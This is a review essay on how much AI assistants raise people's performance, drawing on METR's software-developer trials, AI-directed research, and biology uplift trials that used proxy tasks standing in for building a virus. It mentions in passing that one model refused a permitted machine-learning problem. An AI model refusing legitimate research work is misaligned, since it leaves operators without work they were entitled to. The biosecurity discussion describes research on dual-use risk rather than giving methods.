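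Riedl and Weidmann report that working with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and working with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised them by 23. These gains are augmentation, because they compare the pair with the person alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. To show synergy, the pair must also outscore the model alone. *your smartest employees might be your worst ai collaborators* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives scores of 71% for GPT-4o alone, 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people working with Llama.

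By those figures, people alone scored about 55%, well above Llama. The Llama group is therefore one of the closest laboratory matches to an operator with a weak assistant, and its uplift and synergy ratios would both be about 1.4. People working with GPT-4o would have scored about 84%, for a synergy ratio of about 1.2. These ratios are approximate because they combine numbers from two sources, one of them second-hand, but the gain from the weaker model is still far larger than one would expect from the meta-analyses.

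One reason may be that participants talked with the AI and could question it and try again, while many earlier experiments only displayed an AI's answer. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, looks at questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. People still did better on these with the AI than without it, by 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). If that is in log-odds, as is usual in such models, it would raise a person's chance of answering correctly from 30% to about 49%. People who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on those it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. If they had only copied the AI's answers, they should have gained only on the questions it could solve.

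Two other explanations for the gain should be tested. First, people changed a wrong solo answer to a right one on 17% to 19% of the easiest questions and 31% to 38% of the hardest, which implies that they saw the same questions twice. A second try can help even without an AI, so part of the gain may not have come from the AI. Second, an AI that fails a question asked one way may solve it when a person rephrases it, so some of the "unsolvable" questions may have been solvable. That would be real help, which a tireless assistant can easily give.

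Theory of mind, the ability to work out what a partner knows, predicted how well people worked with the AI but not how well they worked alone. The same person also got better replies when they took more account of the AI's perspective.

The evidence for this link is good, but it doesn't show how far training could improve the skill, because theory of mind was not randomly assigned. The evidence is also too imprecise to establish that people with no theory of mind got no benefit from the AI. The estimate for them is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so a large benefit and serious harm are both possible.

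Collaborative ability seems to be a general skill. When the researchers checked, they found no sign that some people used AI especially well on hard questions and others on easy ones. If the result extends beyond short reasoning questions, a trial could measure an operator's κ on a modest set of tasks and use it to predict their performance on others.

In that experiment only the person adapted. The AI treated every participant the same way, whereas an assistant that serves one person could learn that person's habits and gaps. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) tested a version of this idea. People working with a personalised AI produced campaigns that were more creative than those produced by the AI alone or by people with a generic AI. This gives some support to the expectation that a loyal assistant is more useful than a shared one,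 although the comparison doesn't show what the same people would have produced without AI.

### How far the results carry over to a skilled operator

The 2026 meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and the AI in these is often a generation or two old by the time they appear. As models improve, the AI becomes the stronger partner on more tasks, and pairs then tend to do worse than the AI alone. This change in the mix of experiments could by itself account for the drop in average synergy from −0.23 to −0.35. If average synergy had stayed at its 2024 levels both where the person was stronger and where the AI was, the AI would have to be stronger in about 80% of results, up from 67%, to produce the drop. The old results may still be a fair guide to working with a weak assistant, but on harder tasks than those tested, because a model that runs on a laptop today would probably outscore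 most of the 667 participants on the questions where Llama was the weaker partner.

Few participants resembled a skilled operator. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, supplied 164 of the 370 results in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, perhaps because they had less reason to try hard. An operator who cares about the result may therefore gain more than the average. Expertise in the task made no difference to average synergy in the 2024 data, which was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. But the typical study ended after one session, so these experts had little time to become skilled with the AI.

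The experiments also barely test what a tireless assistant does best. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision, usually about one case at a time. This setup measures the value of a second opinion, but not the value of a hundred attempts made overnight, from which the operator keeps one. Because the analysis needs separate scores for the person and the AI, it also leaves out any task that either can't do alone, such as an analyst's search through several thousand customs records before morning.

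## Trials with skilled professionals in their own work

An operator with years of experience in one kind of work has little in common with a crowdworker answering short questions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial run by METR, is probably the closest published test of such people. The trial followed 16 experienced developers through 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The tools dated from February to June 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now, but the design is still worth copying. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which suggests that asking the operator is an unreliable way to measure a pair.

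### A coin toss for every task

The developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

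Because every developer did some jobs with the AI and some without it, differences in skill between people couldn't produce the result. The developers also had to define each job before the toss, so they couldn't save the easy ones for the AI. Their reported times included any changes a colleague asked for in review, so handing in poor work early would have added to their time later.

The AI jobs were chosen by coin toss but turned out slightly harder than the others, according to the developers' own forecasts. They took 34% longer on a plain comparison of averages, and 19% longer after adjusting for difficulty. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the adjusted figure, so the slowdown was probably real but may have been tiny.

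Dividing the time without AI by the time with it turns these results into uplift ratios.

| | Change in time with AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

### Why the developers didn't notice

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and many hours of using the tools barely changed their minds.

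A developer couldn't spot a 19% slowdown by looking back over a few weeks of work. They do each job once, with or without AI, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. Job times also vary by much more than 19%. One participant estimated 30 minutes for a job that took four hours and seven minutes with AI, and 20 minutes for one that took six minutes without it. Detecting a slowdown that small requires an average over many jobs randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

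The developers got slower even though they were free to ignore the AI. In theory, having an assistant can't hurt a rational operator who knows how good it is, but the trial shows that even experts at the work can badly misjudge the assistant. Some developers may also have accepted working more slowly because it was easier. A few said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell how much this mattered. If it did, the developers benefited in a way that time per task doesn't measure.

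The developers' estimate of their uplift ratio was about 1.5 times the measured ratio. There is no reason to expect the same factor elsewhere, so dividing other self-reports by 1.5 would not correct them. But an operator who sincerely reports a 25% gain may have been less productive with the assistant than without it.

### What slowed them down

Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible causes of the slowdown against screen recordings, interviews and subsets of the data, and found evidence for five. One was that the developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. Another was their expertise, since the slowdown was larger on the kinds of jobs they had often done before. Two others were the size and complexity of the projects, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over years, such as which odd-looking line of code protects users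 of an old version.

The remaining cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to what they accepted. Three quarters said they read every line. In the recordings of AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and another 4% waiting for it.

At those percentages, if a job takes 100 minutes alone and 119 with AI, the developer spends about 11 minutes reviewing the AI's output and about five waiting for it, which together make up most of the extra 19. The developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but by this estimate, prompting the AI and sitting idle took up roughly the time this saved. These figures are approximate because the recordings cover a minority of the jobs.

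The researchers found no good evidence for some possible explanations of the slowdown. Most developers used leading models of the time, few broke the rules, and those who kept an editor much like their usual one slowed down too. Inexperience is harder to rule out. Only 44% had used Cursor before. They slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but an operator with a year's practice has had many times that. Becker and colleagues stress that, with 16 developers, all these subgroup comparisons are suggestive at best.

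Although the trial did not test the AI alone, early evidence suggested that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a job unaided but left out tests, documentation or formatting that the projects required. Few of its attempts would have passed review, so it fits the definition of a weak assistant. The trial made little use of the AI's tirelessness, because the developers mostly worked on one job at a time and had it produce little text by later standards.

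### One developer's account

A participant who maintained a project of about a million lines almost single-handed later wrote about doing 19 jobs over a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. The developer was surprised by how poorly the AI matched the style of the existing code. When asked for a batch of tests, it ignored conventions that were visible in dozens of neighbouring files. After the developer had repeatedly reworded the instructions, it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some bizarre way, and the developer had to start a new session.

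When translating written technical standards into code, the models often reproduced an older version from their training data, even though the task ought to suit a language model. One kept adding a constant that the current standard doesn't include, and generated long justifications for it when the developer objected.

The developer found repetitive jobs more fun with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a game, but didn't think the jobs went faster. Without AI, the developer sat down and wrote code on a project they knew well, and being screen-recorded discouraged distraction. An expert who is being recorded on a short, familiar job works about as fast as a person can, so an assistant has little room to help.

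The same developer doubted that inexperience with the tools explained much of the slowdown, and expected a different way of working to help more. Given the nine AI jobs again, they would write detailed instructions for all nine, run nine agents at once and review each agent's work while the others continued. They would then not have to wait while one agent spent half an hour looking for a file.

### Why the second trial failed

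By August 2025, when METR began a follow-up, many programmers were working in roughly that way. METR recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. It used the same coin toss as before but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
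| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both follow-up intervals include zero. The returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by a little over two standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the ten developers who returned may also have differed from the six who didn't.

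METR doesn't trust these estimates. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing, and some declined to take part. Among those who did, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

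METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but even that could hide a large gain from AI. Suppose the new developers held back one task in ten, and AI would have cut each of those from 20 hours to two. Averaging proportional changes across all tasks, as METR's kind of analysis does, would then give a 23% reduction in time instead of 4%.

Running several agents at once also made "time spent on a task" ambiguous. Suppose an agent works on a job for three hours while its user does something else, and the user spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result. If the job would have taken two hours by hand, the uplift ratio is 0.67 measured by elapsed time and 6 measured by the user's own time. The second figure is usually the relevant one for an operator whose time is scarce, but developers who had been switching between jobs found it hard to report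 how much of their own time each job took.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably too low, and that developers in early 2026 were probably getting more from AI than they had a year before. That seems right, since the people and tasks missing from the data are the ones with the highest expected gains. But other distortions could make the estimates too high. Some developers said that agents had led them to take on more jobs that suit AI, and time saved on a job that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than it appears. People who now use AI all day may also have become slower without it. One developer compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If they have become slower, part of the measured gain is a loss of solo skill, as with the analyst who struggles in the first week without an assistant.

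Refusing to work without AI is a sign that people value it, but it may not be a reliable measure of productivity. Developers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

### Differences between developers and tasks

A few people could gain a great deal even if the average gain is near zero. The blogger TFD (2026) looked for such people in METR's published data, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated that AI cut the time per task by 6% over the whole sample. The estimated cut was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. It was 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most, an uplift ratio of about 1.3.

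The difference between tasks suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much. This evidence is weak, since TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals. The 25% probably owes something to luck, because it is the highest of 57 noisy estimates, although the statistical model pulled extreme values towards the average to limit this.

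TFD also makes a rough allowance for the missing data. If half of all tasks and developers were absent, and the absent ones resembled the top of the observed range, the overall reduction would be about 20%. As the post makes clear, this can't correct the bias, because there is no data on people who never took part. It shows that a substantial gain is compatible with the small one METR measured. It can't rule out a much larger gain, because it assumes that the absent developers gained about as much as the best of those present, and the people who refused may well have gained more.

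METR's plans for replacing the design include shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that every participant does. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but would give keen users of AI even more reason not to take part. The results would also be less precise, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out. METR also intends to study records of how developers use AI in ordinary work, where nobody has to give it up, but these records don't show how the same person would have done without it.

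### When the AI directs the work

In both METR trials, a skilled person decided what to do and the AI helped carry it out. Two cases from late 2026 reverse part of that arrangement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and 24 human experts choose machine learning experiments. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

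For each of eight research problems, a director, either an expert or an AI model, decided which experiments to run and described them in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiments on a single chip and reported the results. The director then planned the next experiment, and the process repeated until 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of real time had passed. The measure was how much chip time the director needed to reach a given score.

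Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The expert baseline was fairly strong, because at least two experts tried each problem and the comparison used the best attempt. The experts had also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

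The experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study were already working with an AI, Opus 4.8, which they directed, so the study measured the effect of replacing the human in that pair. The experts were barred from using AI to design or interpret experiments, and none of them worked with Opus 5.5, so the study can't give an uplift ratio for an expert who has Opus 5.5 as an adviser. It does provide a figure for the AI alone, which METR's trials lack. If the best expert scores 1 and Opus 5.5 scores 2.3, a pair that scored 2 would have an uplift ratio of 2, because the expert's efficiency doubled, but a synergy ratio of only 0.87, because Opus 5.5 would have done better alone.

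We don't know whether a real pair would beat 2.3, but the transcripts suggest one way it might. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model in the study, rarely repeated an experiment. An expert who contributed only this habit might keep the AI from pursuing improvements that were due to chance.

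The problems also favoured the AI because each came with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. Four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. No experts tried the problems without the scoring method, so their efficiency might have fallen as much. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data, which is reasonable for a test of ability, but an operator who needed that problem solved would have got nothing from the model.

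Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months. If that continued, the best model at the end of a year-long trial would be 16 times as efficient as the best one at the start. If efficiency doubled only every five months, the slow end of the confidence interval, it would still be about five times as efficient. The quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. At any of these rates, researchers who recruit experts to work with a weaker assistant may find, before they publish, that newer assistants have overtaken the experts.

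### A proof with the roles reversed

The other case is a result in computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins every point in a network with the least total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. Researchers had long had a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without random choices was extremely close to that speed but didn't reach it. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a method that reaches it without random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

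Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers on their work with the model GPT-6.2 Astra on a problem that had been open for decades. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem.

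This is a self-report, and the developers in METR's study misjudged AI's effect on their own work. But people can more easily tell where an idea came from than how long a job would have taken under other conditions. The researchers were also giving away credit they had good reason to want, which makes their account more believable.

The work resembles the attempt-and-check model, with the AI proposing and people judging, except that the AI here was strong. It is an incomplete measurement of the pair. People working alone had failed for decades, so the uplift ratio is infinite, but that doesn't show how much the three researchers contributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra would have produced a correct proof for anyone who asked, they made little difference to whether the problem was solved. If it had also produced several convincing but wrong proofs, their ability to reject those was essential. An experimenter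 could test this by giving the same problem to the model alone, to the model with an automatic proof checker, and to people with less expertise. Scoring only correctness would still miss the value of a simpler and clearer proof.

A single success also gives no success rate. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems given to it. If both figures describe the same effort, AI had failed on more than 3,300 other problems. Judging AI by the published solutions would overlook those failures, and judging expert pairs by papers like the spanning-tree result would be the same mistake. An operator needs the success rate to decide whether a problem is worth a month of checking.

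## Biology trials: what novices gained and why experts are missing

A language model can't do laboratory work in biology alone, because someone has to handle the samples. Governments and AI developers are especially concerned about uplift in this field, since skills used in medicine can also be used to make weapons. Most participants in biology trials have been beginners. Their results show what happens when an operator can't judge the assistant's work, but they are a poor guide to what a skilled biologist would gain.

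### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks. Three of these, the "core" tasks, together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Such *proxy tasks* are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, used on the assumption that the results carry over.

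Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Participants then worked alone towards stated goals, without instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The developers' safety filters were off, which made the assistants more loyal than the public versions.

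The table shows how many people succeeded, worked out from the percentages in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids accurately | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
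| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

The bottom row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had named in advance. With AI, 5.2% of people completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% without it, an uplift ratio of 0.79. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and people with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

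### Four completions against five

The ratio of 0.79 is almost uninformative because it depends on nine people. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, U would have been 1.23. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), which doesn't mean that AI probably made no difference.

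The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need 250 to 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

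Counting only completions also discards most of the information about what people did in the eight weeks, because someone who never started and someone who failed at the last step both count as failures. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into ordered steps and fitted an *ordinal model*, which compares how far people got. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with AI get past a step, and 50 of 100 without it. The odds of getting past it are 1.5 with AI (60 to 40) and 1 without (50 to 50), so the odds ratio is 1.5. The model combines such comparisons into one odds ratio per task, using data from everyone, including people who finished nothing.

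On this measure the results leaned towards AI. The probability that it helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward even if AI gives no further help. The analysis was also exploratory, and getting further is of little use to someone who needs a finished product, unless more time would have let them finish.

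The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. It estimated U at 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35) for the core workflow and 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) for a similar task outside the trial. The best guess is therefore that AI models of mid-2025 helped the average novice a little, though they may not have helped at all and probably didn't triple that novice's chances.

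### What the forecasters got wrong

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people predicted the results before they were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were biosecurity experts and virologists.

| | Predicted, internet only | Predicted, with AI | Implied U |
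|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

All the predictions are medians, and the last column divides one by the other. A true success rate of 27% would have produced about 21 completions in the AI group instead of four, so the trial refuted that number. It didn't rule out the forecasters' expected uplift of 2.3, which lies inside the confidence interval. The virologists were furthest off on how many novices would succeed, yet the ratio between their two predictions almost matches the pooled model's 1.32. That may be a coincidence, but people who know a job well could easily overrate beginners and still judge an assistant's contribution realistically.

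After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would raise that estimate to 0.7%. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

### Wrong advice and clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found another cause.

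In the DNA task, people had to choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 then succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate in the manual part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about double the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

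In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice about a choice that required no manual skill. If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested any materials, and 41% of them had still succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. U for that task would then have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. These estimates are probably too high, since the people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful than the rest.

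In the attempt-and-check model, these novices accepted too much bad work. A trained biologist might well have rejected some of the advice immediately. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore an unreliable guide to what a novice could do now. In November 2026, the team still described trials with newer models as future work.

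The AI users seem to have noticed the problem. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. By contrast, the software developers in METR's study never noticed that AI had slowed them down, perhaps because a slowdown is harder to notice than a failed experiment.

### The case for description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States attempted a harmless three-day task. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. On the first attempt, three of the five people with an AI model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it, which gives a U of 3. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable would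 occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the group without AI, but the individual results it describes add up to two, so U is either 1.3 or 2. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which narrows the difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop seeking statistical significance in uplift trials because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of what happened at each stage, in a task designed so that someone who fails one stage can still attempt the next. For example, their own notes show that in early sessions, a version of the model that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

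Ten people are enough to reveal how an assistant fails. The Active Site trial also supports studying individual work closely, since reading the participants' notebooks explained more than the headline comparison did. But records from a few people can't show whether AI doubles the success rate or has no effect, because differences between those people could account for the result. Random assignment to large groups is meant to even out those differences. The notebooks were also useful because they came from 77 people, enough to count how many went wrong at each point.

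They also recommend a task so hard that almost nobody completes it without AI, because otherwise there is no room for uplift to appear. This conflicts with Active Site's experience. Such a task works if AI has a very large effect, but when the effect is modest, almost nobody in either group finishes, and the trial ends up comparing four people with five. Scoring each stage separately avoids most of this problem.

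### A fourfold gain on paper

Novices gain far more from AI on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices had backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without it.

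The headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so U is about 3.4. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the study was designed to give them ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also compares novices with AI to experts without it, so it can't show whether AI narrows or widens the gap between them.

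The models often scored higher alone than with novices. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and AI alone scored 49.2%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. The clearest exception was a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense when the model is far better at the questions than the person. Deferring as much would harm a skilled operator with a weaker assistant.

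Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so it also counts anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. It still suggests that refusals had little effect on the scores.

### Why the gain shrank in the laboratory

The laboratory requires manual skill as well as the knowledge that AI improves, but this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that success requires both a good plan and manual skill, and that AI triples the chance of a good plan without affecting manual skill. It would then triple the chance of success too, however clumsy the person is. A large gain on paper should therefore produce the same relative gain in the laboratory, even if few people finish.

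The gain on written tests didn't carry over to the lab, because AI doesn't seem to have improved people's plans much. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner in the DNA task, but people with and without AI requested the right materials at similar rates. The gain was therefore missing even from the part of the work that involved only reading and choosing. The important difference may be between answering a test question and running a project, more than between written and physical work.

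Experts usually write test questions in precise terms and include what the model needs. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that there is a question to ask, describe the situation and judge the reply. People in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues had trouble with the same steps. In the laboratory trial, two in five participants never showed the AI a picture of their work, although the models could read images. The amount of AI use didn't predict success at growing cells, so more of the same use would probably not have helped.

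The internet group also had more ways to catch up in the laboratory. Its members could watch someone perform a technique on video, see their own attempt fail and try again. Someone answering a test question without AI gets no such feedback. Because 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, even a perfect assistant couldn't have produced a U above 1.8. On the written tests, people without AI averaged 5%, so U could have been as high as 20.

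Leading models still have trouble with open-ended laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Those criteria follow what the laboratory actually did, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Opus 5.5 did better than experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's machine learning problems, but those problems came with fast and reliable scores.

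Reilly and colleagues also found that the agents interpreted past experiments well, and that a one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the knowledge they needed. A skilled operator could supply hints that a novice usually couldn't. This is some reason to expect an expert with AI to do much better in a laboratory than the AI's score or the novices' results suggest. The gains may still be modest in practice. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

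### The combinations nobody has tried

By mid-2026, 11 published trials had compared people with and without AI on biology tasks. Sorting the trials by participants' skill and by setting shows where evidence is missing.

| Participants | Written work | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Large gains on tests, smaller or uncertain gains on plans | No significant gain in two trials |
| People with some training | No clear gain in a few small trials | No trial found |
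| Experts | Gains in most trials, some significant | No trial found |

The public record has no trial in which trained biologists do real experiments with and without an assistant, which is the case closest to a skilled operator. A search can miss unpublished work, including any trials companies have kept private.

Even paper-based trials of experts are recent. Of the seven leading AI developers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had reported a controlled human trial by July 2025. That trial compared groups of eight to ten people.

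Two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a new model, go further. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult but published laboratory procedure. Anthropic counted the errors, out of a possible 18, that were serious enough to make the whole procedure fail. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. The ten who used an earlier model averaged 6.6.

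Unusually, this trial also tested the AI alone, which averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, slightly fewer than the biologists using it. The groups were too small for the difference to mean anything, but there is no sign that the biologists added anything to the written plan. They might add a great deal when carrying it out, and according to the card, even a perfect plan would leave much of the difficulty ahead.

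The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports an exercise on defending crops against a hypothetical disease. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone expert in using AI. Three specialised in plant disease and three didn't. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and the card suggests the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result fits the card's explanation. But six teams are too few to rule out an advantage for specialists.

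The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. If the estimate means one person working eight hours a day, the teams used 32 hours of human labour instead of 580, a ratio of about 18. But no team worked without AI, so the ratio depends on the graders' guess, and experts' guesses about METR's first software trial were badly wrong. The real ratio could be far below 18 and still be impressive.

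According to the same card, the model did better on scientific tasks when the user knew more science. The generalists' success doesn't necessarily contradict this, because they also held doctorates in biology and each worked with an AI specialist. General training may be enough to ask good questions and reject bad answers, with the model supplying the specialised facts. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

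### Do experts gain first?

Some people who study these risks think trials of novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they'll get useful help from a model long before beginners can. If governments wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they'll get the warning late. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

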